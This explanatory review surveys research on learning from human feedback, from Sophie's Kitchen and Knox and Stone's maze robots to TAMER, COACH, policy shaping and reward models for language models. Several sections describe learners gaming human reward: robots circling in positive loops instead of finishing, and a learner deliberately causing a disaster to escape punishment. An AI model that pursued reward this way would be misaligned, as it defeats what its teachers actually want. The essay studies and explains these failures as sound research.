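A positive bonus c added to the reward at every step favours longer attempts if the learner can choose how long an attempt lasts. If every attempt has the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the best one stays the best. The same is true if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, because every policy then gains c / (1 − γ).

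In a hypothetical kitchen with no discounting, each action before the cake is finished earns -0.04, and the action that finishes it earns 1. A 28-action route is worth 1 − 27 × 0.04 = -0.08, and a 38-action route is worth -0.48, so the shorter route is better. Adding 0.1 to every reward makes the longer route better, because it is now worth 3.32 and the shorter one 2.72. Sophie would do better still by never finishing, because each action before the cake is finished now earns 0.06.

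A harsh teacher can cause the opposite problem. If every action earns -0.3 and γ is 0.75, carrying on forever is worth -1.2, while a disaster earns -1 and ends the attempt. If Sophie needs at least nine more actions before the one that finishes the cake, her best policy is to cause a disaster by putting the eggs in the oven. So a designer can't make human reward safe just by subtracting something from it.

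### What happened when people trained far-sighted learners?

Knox and Stone first checked how positive human reward was. They noted that 16 of Sophie's 18 players had sent more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training. They then added up each trainer's rewards in two of their own earlier studies, in which 27 people had taught a learner to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. All but one of these 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception had given equal amounts. The totals were positive even for the eight Tetris learners that could not clear ten lines a game.

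Unlike the 69.8% from Sophie's Kitchen, these totals account for the size of each reward. It doesn't matter here whether people gave more praise than the learner deserved, because the learner gains just as much from a loop of fairly earned rewards.

Knox and Stone then built a fixed model of each car trainer's rewards and had new learners with different discount factors practise on the models. Each learner made 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. By the end, all 19 learners with a discount factor of 1 had the worst possible score, as did 18 of the 19 with 0.99. But on every model, the learner with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than the one with 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing learners, and each kept driving around roughly the same circuit.

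With a discount factor of 1, the learners did well at the task at first, then quickly got worse at it as further practice made them better at collecting reward.

However, the 19 people had originally trained a learner that considered only immediate reward. They might have rewarded a learner differently if it also considered future reward. Knox and Stone therefore recruited 42 people online to train a robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. One key sent a reward of 1 and another sent -1, and people could press them repeatedly to give stronger feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

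The robot built a model of its trainer's rewards and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move. This let it find nearly the best policy for those rewards within a few moves, so slow learning can't explain its failures.

Robots with higher discount factors succeeded less often. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with 0.9 (p = .03) or 1 (p < .001). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant (p = .44), but with only 10 and 8 people in those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

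Generous trainers did worst. In each group, Knox and Stone could draw a line between the robots that never reached the water and the rest, with all the failures on the side of more positive reward. Afterwards, 35 of the 42 reward models (83%) contained at least one positive loop. (Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give 66.7%, but that matches the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward.)

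Even among the people who gave mostly negative reward, half created a loop. The seven who did not create one all gave less than 63 units of positive reward for every 100 of negative. Balancing praise and criticism evenly would therefore not have been enough to rule out loops in this maze.

People did adapt to the robot. All ten trainers gave mostly positive reward when the discount factor was 0, but most trainers gave mostly negative reward when it was 0.99 or 1. One person whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 said it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. This trainer came to rely on punishment, whereas Sophie's players may have given up on it because it seemed to have no effect. How positive people's feedback is therefore depends partly on the learner, but these trainers often adjusted too little or too late.

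### Sending the learner back to the start

If finishing is a poor choice for the learner because it ends the rewards, one solution is to let the rewards continue afterwards. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) reports a second maze experiment with 107 people. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start, and the learner counted the rewards it could earn from there as a consequence of reaching the water. In the first experiment, each attempt was a separate episode, and the learner counted no rewards beyond the water.

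The earlier arithmetic shows why this helps. If every action earns 0.5 and reaching the goal earns 1, a loop is still worth 2. A robot that keeps travelling from the start to the goal earns the same 0.5 on every ordinary move but 1 each time it arrives, so its policy is worth more than 2. Both policies now get the same general bonus for acting, so the extra reward at the goal makes the second worth more. A loop could still be worth more if the teacher gave more reward per move for circling than for making progress.

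Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, although the differences among factors below 1 were not significant. Robots with a factor of 1 did somewhat worse, as Knox and Stone expected, because undiscounted rewards can add up without limit when a task never ends. Trainers who gave a more positive mix of rewards were also no longer at a disadvantage, and with discount factors of 0.9 or lower, their robots were more successful.

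The robot in this experiment could recalculate the value of every square in the maze. In larger tasks, learners usually concentrate on states near their current one, and Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken. Knox and Stone tested a robot that mostly updated nearby squares in the never-ending version of the maze, with a discount factor of 0.99. It took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the robot that updated every square.

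Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward was again the cause. Every square started with a value of zero, and praise raised the values of squares the robot had already visited. Unexplored squares, including those near the water, then looked worse. The robot stayed in familiar places, so its trainer never had a chance to reward it for getting closer to the goal. Starting with higher values would encourage exploration, but they point out that too much exploration would make the robot seem to ignore its trainer.

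In a final experiment with 59 people, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. Punishing every move until the robot finished would no longer work, because the robot could end the punishment sooner by falling into the pit. The robot that updated every square again did best in the never-ending version. When attempts were separate, it reached the water a tenth as often as the robot that mostly updated nearby squares (p = .04). Knox and Stone think the second robot was worse at finding loops, so maximising the human reward less well may have helped it reach the water.

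### Why did 17 of 18 players succeed with Sophie?

Nearly everyone in the first Sophie's Kitchen study taught the robot to bake a cake, even though the robot's discount factor of 0.75 was high enough for a loop to beat the goal. This is an objection to the claim that positive loops are so attractive, because if they were, more players should have failed.

Their success shows that a loop is not inevitable, but several features of the game made one less likely. The discount factor was 0.75, which is low for reinforcement learning, where programmers who write the reward function rarely go below 0.9. In the earlier example, a player could make finishing the better choice merely by withholding reward for backward steps. Knox and Stone found that all previous systems for learning from human reward had also discounted the future unusually heavily, and they argue that positive loops justify doing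 so.

Sophie was also slow to learn the value of a loop. Suppose it picks up the spoon and puts it down again, earning 0.5 for each action, with both Q-values starting at zero. Under the game's learning rule, neither Q-value passes 1 until the player's 16th reward. Sophie could start repeating the cycle much earlier if its other options were still worth nothing, but a player would have to reward this pointless routine many times before it could compete with finishing the cake.

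Sophie's random choices would also have helped. Even if the spoon had the highest value, Sophie could pick up the flour instead and give the player something more useful to reward.

How attempts ended may also have mattered. If the update after a finished cake included the value of the next attempt's starting state, Sophie was learning a never-ending task of the kind that worked well in the maze. Otherwise, Sophie was learning as if no rewards could follow a finished cake. Knox and Stone class the game as having separate attempts.

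So the players' success is evidence against the idea that human reward always ruins a learner, but it does not show that the algorithm had the right objective. With the same players, Sophie might have done worse if she had given more weight to future rewards or learned more from each reward.

### Do people stop rewarding repetition?

The best protection against a loop is a teacher who notices it. A person watching Sophie repeat the same actions with the spoon will probably lose patience and stop rewarding them, while a fixed reward function would keep giving the same reward.

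A player can end the spoon loop much faster by penalising it than by going silent. Suppose that Sophie always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, and that both actions in the loop earn 0.5 for three rounds. Picking up the spoon then has a Q-value of 0.44. If both actions start to earn -0.5, this value falls below zero in the third round of penalties, and Sophie tries something else. If the player goes silent instead, the only reward left is the game's -0.04, and the value stays above zero for another 15 rounds.

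Experiments with virtual dogs suggest that people only partly withdraw their rewards. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to help train dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of a garden. Each of 24 dogs made one move, and people responded on a scale from a mild shock (-1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses to six moves that formed a loop, taking a dog along part of the path and back through the garden.

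The loop earned 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. Many rewarded any move that kept a dog on the path, even a move away from the house, so a dog could collect reward just by pacing back and forth.

People did not seem to think that dogs ignored future rewards. When the researchers asked whether a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises rather than get nothing, 92% said it would. The loop involved roughly the same trade-off. But people judged separate dogs, so no one saw a dog go around the loop even once.

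The second experiment was closer to ordinary training. Thirty-seven people taught one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it appeared to improve, and on the last day it went around the loop once. The average total fell to 0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave a positive total. Participants had been reducing their rewards for correct moves since the third day, though these rewards remained positive on average.

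This is some evidence that people gradually withdraw praise from a learner, but it covers only one trip around the loop, so it can't show what they would do on later trips. In a later experiment, some of the dogs actually learned by maximising reward, and they went back along the path to earn more. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reports that people kept rewarding the intermediate steps in a way the dogs could exploit. We therefore can't rely on people's impatience to prevent this.

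In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues suggest two ways for the teacher to end the loop. The teacher can reward the dog only when it enters the house, or punish backward moves enough to cancel the rewards for forward ones. The first option gives up the step-by-step help that makes a human teacher useful. The second requires the teacher to catch and punish every way of going back, which takes more work as the task grows.

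Withdrawing praise can also damage good behaviour. According to Cederborg and colleagues, work on the chat agent Cobot found that people stop giving positive reward once a learner seems to have learned its task. A learner that maximises reward can't distinguish this from people no longer wanting the behaviour. As the rewards disappear, it loses its incentive to keep doing what it was taught, unless finishing the task brings some other reward.

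### What does the misreading cost?

In a small task with a patient teacher, the harm may be little more than wasted time, although the first study can't show how much time Sophie's players lost.

The problem gets worse as the learner becomes better at maximising reward and looks further ahead. In Knox and Stone's experiments, such learners could fail completely with trainers whose rewards would have been good enough for a short-sighted learner.

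Designers can avoid this by keeping the learner short-sighted, but they then lose much of the benefit of planning. Knox and Stone measured this loss in the never-ending maze by testing robots that had learned to reach the water reliably. In the first test, they started each robot from ten different squares off the usual route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. Some robots may have had more practice in those parts of the maze, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

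The researchers then blocked the usual route two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with 0.9. None of the robots with lower discount factors did. They had learned which moves their trainers liked, but not that the goal was to reach the water.

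## If human feedback is not reward, what is it?

Much of the feedback people gave Sophie makes more sense as a message about what they wanted than as a reward for the robot to maximize. Between 2009 and 2017, researchers built several learners on this idea. Some treated a reward as a sample of the teacher's approval, some as a judgment that might be wrong, and some as a sign that the learner had improved. Others also drew conclusions when the teacher gave no feedback. These learners avoid some of the problems that arise when teachers reward generously or change how they reward over time, but none of them can tell when a reward is about the next action.

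### Do people teach with incentives or with messages?

A dog owner who gives a biscuit for each step towards the house may be offering an incentive, so that the dog walks there to get more biscuits, or signalling that the dog is going the right way. Ho and colleagues explain this difference in *Social is special*, a theoretical paper that reports no new experiments. In one of their examples, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to share when he is away, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep sharing without him.

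Q-learning puts Sophie in the position of the daughter who shares only for praise.

In simple tasks, teachers who use reward as an incentive behave the same way as teachers who use it as a message. If a learner only has to press the right lever once, both will reward the correct press. In their 2019 experiments, Ho and colleagues therefore used the multi-step task described earlier, in which a virtual dog walks to a house. Praise for each correct step tells the dog where to go, but it can also create a positive loop. A teacher should remove the loop if the praise is meant as an incentive, but has no reason to if it is meant as a message.

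Nearly everyone in the first experiment created a loop, but the scale mixed shocks and biscuits with scolding and praise, so some people might have been thinking of physical feedback and others of spoken feedback. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments, and the other half only spoken ones. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created loops, compared with 35 of 40 in the spoken group.

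People might also stop creating loops once the dog has learned. In the earlier experiment, the improving dog had behaved perfectly for only two days before it went around the loop. Ho and colleagues gave 41 new people a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days. The average total for the loop fell to 0.19, which was not significantly above zero. But people were still rewarding the correct steps. Someone trying to remove an incentive could have cut those rewards much sooner.

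In the most direct test, 540 people each spent ten game days training a learner that responded to their feedback. In one version, the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Four of the six types of learner maximised reward. The other two treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct, and used it to update the probability of every policy the teacher might have in mind.

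People managed to teach all six types to stay on the path, but only the learners that looked for messages in the feedback reliably finished the task. The others kept collecting praise along the way. A simulated teacher succeeded with all six types by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, but people did not switch to this method. In one version they even gave slightly more reward to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

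This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design good incentives, but weaker evidence that they intend to send messages, because someone could think of praise as a reward and fail to notice the loop. Ho and colleagues point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning make this mistake. In the first experiment, a group of 15 people did roughly what the message account predicts, rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither account predicted.

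The results also seem to conflict with those from Knox and Stone's maze, where people did adapt to far-sighted robots and gave most of them mostly negative reward. But Ho and colleagues measured rewards for correct steps, while Knox and Stone counted all rewards. Both findings would hold if people kept praising correct steps and punished wrong ones more harshly.

The first experiment also bears on positive bias. Each person judged all 24 possible moves once, and the average response was -0.03 on a scale from -1 to 1, so people did not lean towards praise. Sophie's players judged whatever Sophie happened to do, which may explain part of their 69.8%. They also had more reason to be encouraging, because they spent half an hour with one robot, whereas each dog made a single move.

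### Predicting what the teacher will approve of

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed TAMER for tasks where trial and error is expensive, such as driving a car or investing money. TAMER was the learner in several of the Tetris experiments described earlier.

The argument for predicting approval one action at a time is that the learner doesn't need to add up future rewards if the teacher has already considered each action's consequences. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of checkers, where the only reward may come at the end of the game, so an ordinary learner has to work out which of its many moves mattered. A human teacher can object to a bad move straight away because they can see where it leads.

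TAMER repeats these steps:

1. If the teacher has sent a reward, TAMER compares it with the reward it had predicted for the recent action and moves the prediction towards the real one.
2. It predicts the reward for each action it could take now.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

If Ĥ(s,a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, the rule for choosing is:

a = argmax Ĥ(s,a)

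Here argmax means "the action that gives the highest value". People take time to respond, so TAMER can also divide a reward among several recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it.

In a world as small as the kitchen, where the learner could keep a separate prediction for each action in each state, TAMER would be almost the same as Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. The main difference is that TAMER makes no update when the teacher is silent. In larger tasks, it predicts reward from features of the situation, so praise for a move in one Tetris position also affects its predictions for similar positions.

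This lets TAMER learn quickly. By their third game of Tetris, its learners cleared about 66 lines on average, while none of the four other methods that Knox and colleagues list cleared more than 5. But a TAMER learner can only be as good as its teacher's feedback allows, and some of the other methods did far better with enough practice. One averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

TAMER only has to rank the actions correctly, so a player who adds 0.2 to every reward does no harm once Sophie has tried all the actions. Before then, generous rewards can keep Sophie from trying other actions. If Sophie makes a useless turn and the player sends 0.3 to be kind, the predicted reward for that turn rises above zero, while the predictions for the six untried actions stay at zero. Sophie will then make the same turn whenever it is in that state, until the player penalises the turn.

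### Treating feedback as a verdict that may be wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, ignore the size of a reward and treat it as a label saying that an action was right or wrong. They assume that each label is correct with probability C, which they call the teacher's consistency. For an action in a given state, let d be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, the probability that it is right is:

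Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Suppose that the player's labels are correct 80% of the time and that picking up the bowl has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. Then C is 0.8 and d is 2, so the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, because each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. Five "right" labels and three "wrong" labels give the same probability, 0.94, as two "right" labels alone. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels they give.

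The learner still learns its Q-values from the game's own rewards, not from the labels. To choose an action, it multiplies each action's probability based on the Q-values by its probability from the labels, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If Sophie's seven opening actions all have the same Q-value, two labels in favour of picking up the bowl raise the chance of that action from 14% to 24%.

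Griffith and colleagues also give a version for when only one action in each state is right, so that praise for one action counts against the others. In that version, the chance of picking up the bowl would be 73%. This version would learn faster from good advice, but its assumption doesn't suit the kitchen, where more than one object is a sensible first choice for Sophie.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them back into values. Counting does produce a number, but the learner does not add up predicted future labels. Praise can raise the probability that an action is right to at most 1, so Sophie gains nothing by delaying the cake to collect more praise.

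Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the teacher. They measured how much feedback improved on learning without it, as a percentage of the greatest possible improvement. When the teacher gave perfect feedback on every move, policy shaping scored 77% in Pac-Man, compared with 54% for a learner that added the feedback to the game's reward. In Frogger, the scores were 45% and 11%. When the teacher commented on half of the moves and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still did better in Frogger, with 22% against 5%. In Pac-Man it scored 13% against 17%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

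Cederborg and colleagues then tested policy shaping with 26 people, setting C at 0.7. The volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games with the help of their labels.

| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
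| People given no explanation of silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because its labels were based on only one way to win, so it often marked other good moves as wrong. The experiment shows that ordinary people's labels are good enough for policy shaping, but not how much the method itself contributed, because no learner treated the same labels as reward.

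Policy shaping represents a lenient teacher poorly because it assumes that praise and criticism are equally reliable. Suppose a player approves of 90% of right moves and 40% of wrong ones, and that half of all moves are right. The player's labels are then correct 75% of the time. With C set at 0.75, the learner gives this player's praise too much weight and their criticism too little. After two approvals, it calculates a probability of 0.90 that a move is right, but the true figure is 0.84. After one disapproval, it calculates 0.25, but the true figure is 0.14.

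### Praise for doing better than before

TAMER and policy shaping assume that the same action in the same state deserves the same response throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by having people train a virtual dog online. The dog had to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones.

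For the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares. Others saw a passable dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, or a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from -50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog gave its first step an average of 9.8, compared with -18.3 from those who had seen the passable dog and -10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

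So people praised a step that improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised the same step when it did not. The instructions probably strengthened this effect, because they told people in advance how good their dog was and showed them examples. Sophie's players had to judge that for themselves.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner called COACH around this result. They describe feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner currently does:

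A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of carrying on as usual from s.

Suppose a player thinks that turning away from the shelf is worth 0.2, picking up the spoon 0.5 and picking up the bowl 0.8. While Sophie always turns away, picking up the spoon is an improvement and earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Once Sophie always picks up the bowl, the spoon earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Picking up the bowl now earns 0, because it is no better than usual, so the player can stop praising it.

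COACH doesn't need to calculate these values, because it takes them from the teacher's feedback. It adjusts θ, the numbers that determine its policy, by this rule:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The learning rate is α, the feedback is f, and π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The symbol ∇ denotes the change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s,a) gives rare actions a larger adjustment, which makes up for how seldom the learner tries them.

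This rule offers some protection against a generous teacher. If a player adds the same bonus to the feedback for every action, the adjustments cancel out on average, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and can't all rise. But that takes many tries, and Sophie might visit a state only once or twice. Whatever action it happens to take there will become more likely if the player praises it.

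COACH and TAMER differ most clearly when praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a wheeled robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The reward was much less than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still, and driving forward then had the higher predicted reward. With COACH, any praise for staying still would have made the robot more likely to stay still.

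One of the researchers also taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that did not require combining simpler behaviours. The trainer knew how COACH worked and used techniques that suited it, so the difference might be smaller for untrained people.

COACH's account of feedback does not fit everything Sophie's players did. It predicts that praise will fade as the robot improves, but the players gave rewards more often during the first three quarters of the session. The extra praise would not have harmed a COACH learner, because praising a correct action only reinforces it.

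### What silence can mean

When a player did not respond to an action, Sophie treated the silence as a reward of zero from the player. TAMER, policy shaping and COACH generally learn nothing from silence.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that silence is informative if the learner knows the teacher's habits. If the teacher praises every good move and ignores bad ones, silence means the move was bad, whereas silence from a teacher who comments only on mistakes means it was good.

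Their model has three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. If they think it was right, they stay silent with probability μ₊, and if they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋. This gives:

P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A teacher might misjudge 10% of moves, and ignore 10% of the moves they think are right and 90% of those they think are wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.18 after a right move and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the move had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, silence lowers that chance to 18%. If the two rates of ignoring moves were swapped, silence would raise it to 82%. If the teacher responds equally often to both kinds of move, it stays at 50%.

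Loftin and colleagues built one learner, SABL, that needs these habits specified in advance, and another, I-SABL, that infers them during training. I-SABL can use situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. If the teacher usually gives no feedback after wrong actions there, silence elsewhere probably means "wrong" too.

Teachers' habits vary too much for a designer to interpret everyone's feedback the same way. In two studies with volunteers, Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the right moves and more than half of the wrong ones. People usually responded only to right moves in 125 sessions, to both in 93, and only to wrong moves in 6. The researchers also ran similar studies with paid online workers, who usually responded to both in 446 of 519 sessions. The volunteers included dog trainers,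 and the paid workers earned a bonus if the learner did well, so either difference could have affected how they taught.

If some of Sophie's players praised good moves and ignored bad ones, a learner that knew their habits could have recovered the missing criticism.

The researchers also used the paid workers' sessions to test whether people avoid punishing an appealing learner, which they showed as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. People responded mainly to right moves in 14% of the sessions with the dog and in 9% to 12% of those with the other three, so any effect of the dog's looks was small.

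Loftin and colleagues report that their learners needed less feedback than learners that treated feedback as a number. But the task was simple. A rat appeared at the edge of the screen and the dog had to run towards it. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so there was no sequence of actions to learn and positive loops could not occur.

In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues apply the same idea to longer tasks. Their learner starts with a list of possible goals, such as moving the blue chair to the purple room, and works out the best actions for each. It counts an action as right for a goal if no other action would reach that goal better, and it uses the teacher's feedback to decide which goal is most likely. Thirty online workers each trained a virtual dog on six tasks, and the dog learned 90% of them.

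Unlike the short-sighted robots in the maze, a learner that has identified the goal can plan a new route to it without treating praise as something to collect. It needs a list of possible goals and a reliable map of the world. The study didn't compare this approach with a learner that maximised reward, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much the approach helped.

Silence is harder to interpret in longer tasks. Peng and colleagues note that it could mean "try something else" or "keep going".

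Cederborg and colleagues found that treating silence as approval improved learning in Pac-Man, even with people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". The improvement may have had little to do with what people meant. The recorded games contained many good moves, and the learner also did better when the researchers labelled every recorded move "good" than when they labelled every one "bad".

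### How the readings fit what Sophie's players did

| How the learner treats feedback | Mostly positive rewards | Anticipatory rewards | Changes during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to maximise | Can make a loop worth more than finishing | Credits the previous action | Combines old and new rewards as if they meant the same |
| Approval to predict (TAMER) | Unharmed by an equal bonus for every action, but may repeat the first action it is praised for | Credits recent actions | Can unlearn an action when praise becomes weaker |
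| Label that may be wrong (policy shaping) | No gain from delaying the goal, but trusts a lenient teacher's praise too much | Credits the previous action | Gives early and late labels equal weight |
| Improvement on current behaviour (COACH) | An equal bonus cancels out over many tries | Credits recent actions | Allows praise to fade as the learner improves |
| Message that includes silence (SABL and I-SABL) | Can treat missing praise as criticism | Credits the previous action | Assumes that the teacher's habits stay the same |

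The alternatives help most with positive bias. COACH is also designed for feedback that changes as the learner improves, but it would not detect when a player switched from giving hints to judging past actions.

None of them solves the problem of anticipatory reward, and policy shaping could make it worse. Suppose a player sends five hints to pick up the bowl, each just after Sophie makes the same useless turn. With C at 0.8, the learner assigns a 99.9% probability to the turn being right. The formula treats the five labels as independent evidence, although they all come from the same misunderstanding. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, noting that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

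Thomaz helped develop policy shaping after finding anticipatory rewards in Sophie's Kitchen, but Griffith and colleagues left it to future work to determine which action a label refers to. With Nexi, people could use extra buttons for planned actions to indicate which action they meant. With Sophie's object-specific rewards, a learner could instead have treated a positive click on the empty bowl as a label for picking it up.

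These methods also can't correct for a teacher who praises every part of a loop. If a player always approves when Sophie picks up the spoon and when it puts the spoon down, all of these learners may learn that both actions are right. But a learner that isn't maximising future reward doesn't seek out the loop, so the player has much less to undo. With policy shaping, putting the spoon down is rated more likely wrong than right as soon as it has more "wrong" labels than "right" ones.

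### When is it safe to treat feedback as reward?

Treating feedback as reward is reasonable when each choice is independent of the others, as in the task with the rats. The learner can't use one action to set up praise for another, so the action that earns the most reward is also the one the teacher likes best. A learner that treats feedback as reward may still learn more slowly than one that also learns from the teacher's silence.

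In longer tasks, how to interpret feedback depends on whether the teacher cares about the actions themselves or only about the result. Cederborg and colleagues give dancing as an example where the actions matter, so it is natural to treat feedback as a judgment of each one. If only the final state matters, a teacher would have to make the rewards add up to the same total whichever route the learner took, which few people could keep track of in Sophie's Kitchen.

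A designer can also make the reward approach safer by changing the task or the learner, as Knox and Stone did in the maze. MacGlashan and colleagues mention two other systems that had some success using human feedback as reward. One controlled a prosthetic arm, and the other was Cobot, which had some success even though its users' rewards tapered off.

### From these algorithms to current systems

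Researchers designed TAMER, policy shaping, COACH and SABL for one person teaching one fairly simple learner. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later used neural networks to extend policy shaping to worlds with too many states to list (*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*). They tested their version only in simulation, where on average it matched or beat the alternatives.

Robot researchers have not settled on one way to interpret feedback. The 2025 study of cute robots still had to guard against positive loops. The two 2026 studies of people taking over from a robot avoid part of the problem by using corrections instead.

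Developers of language models collect human feedback on a much larger scale, often by asking people which of two answers is better. They commonly train a model to predict these judgments, much as TAMER predicts approval, and then use reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted score.

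## Do people's ratings of language models carry the same mixed messages?

People who rate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, probably also mix other messages with their judgments, but the argument for this is mostly by analogy. Sophie's players taught one learner live and watched it respond, while most people who rate a language model judge finished answers and never see the model learn from their ratings, so they can't adjust their teaching to its progress. None of the studies behind this comparison repeated the Sophie's Kitchen tests with these raters.

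The effect of a rater's generosity also depends on the rating method. A player's generosity directly raised Sophie's reward, but much language model training uses a method that removes part of this effect.

### Choosing between two answers

When people choose the better of two answers to the same request, developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. As Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, explain, the conventional method is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as depending on the difference between two scores:

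P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns their difference into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen.

Suppose answer A deserves a score of 1.0 and answer B deserves 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so a rater should choose A about 65% of the time. A generous rater who adds 0.5 to every score would give A 1.5 and B 0.9. The difference is still 0.6, so this rater should also choose A about 65% of the time.

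Now suppose the rater adds 0.8 to B alone, because B is friendlier and the rater wants to encourage that. B is now worth 1.2, the difference is -0.2, and the rater chooses A only 45% of the time. The result would be the same if the rater found B no better but added the 0.8 because they wanted future answers to be as short as B. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can't distinguish encouragement or a request from a judgment of quality.

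Collecting more choices doesn't help if the raters share the habit. If only half of them add the 0.8, A wins about 55% of the time overall. The reward model still ranks A first, but it estimates the difference as 0.19 instead of 0.6.

Only differences between scores matter, so a developer could add 5 to every score and the model would fit the choices equally well. The added 5 is harmless if the language model receives one score per finished answer, since every answer gains the same amount. It could matter if the developer added up scores over a whole conversation, because longer conversations would receive the bonus more times, as longer attempts did in the kitchen.

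Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now use synthetic training data generated from written principles as well as comparisons, although human feedback still plays a central part.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so the rater's generosity doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison between two answers. Suppose generous users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers they rate and strict users to 50%, and neither group cares whether an answer is warm or plain. If generous users give 80% of the ratings for warm answers but only 20% of those for plain answers, 82% of the ratings for warm answers will be positive, compared with 58% for plain answers. A reward model trained on these ratings without information about who gave them will learn to score warm answers higher, although neither group prefers them.

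If both groups rated both kinds of answer equally often, each kind would get 70%. Generosity therefore does the most harm when it is correlated with some feature of the answers. Feedback from many people may help, because each person's habits then count for less. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on graded reactions to single answers. For the same amount of data, the models did better when the reactions came from ten times as many users.

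Thumbs ratings lean positive. In a sample of 563,612 ratings that users gave to conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that 79.8% were thumbs-up. That is higher than the 69.8% average for Sophie's players, but it is even weaker evidence of generosity, because chatbot users rate so few answers. The 372 software developers in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used the thumbs buttons on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks, while Sophie's players sent 0.77 rewards per action.

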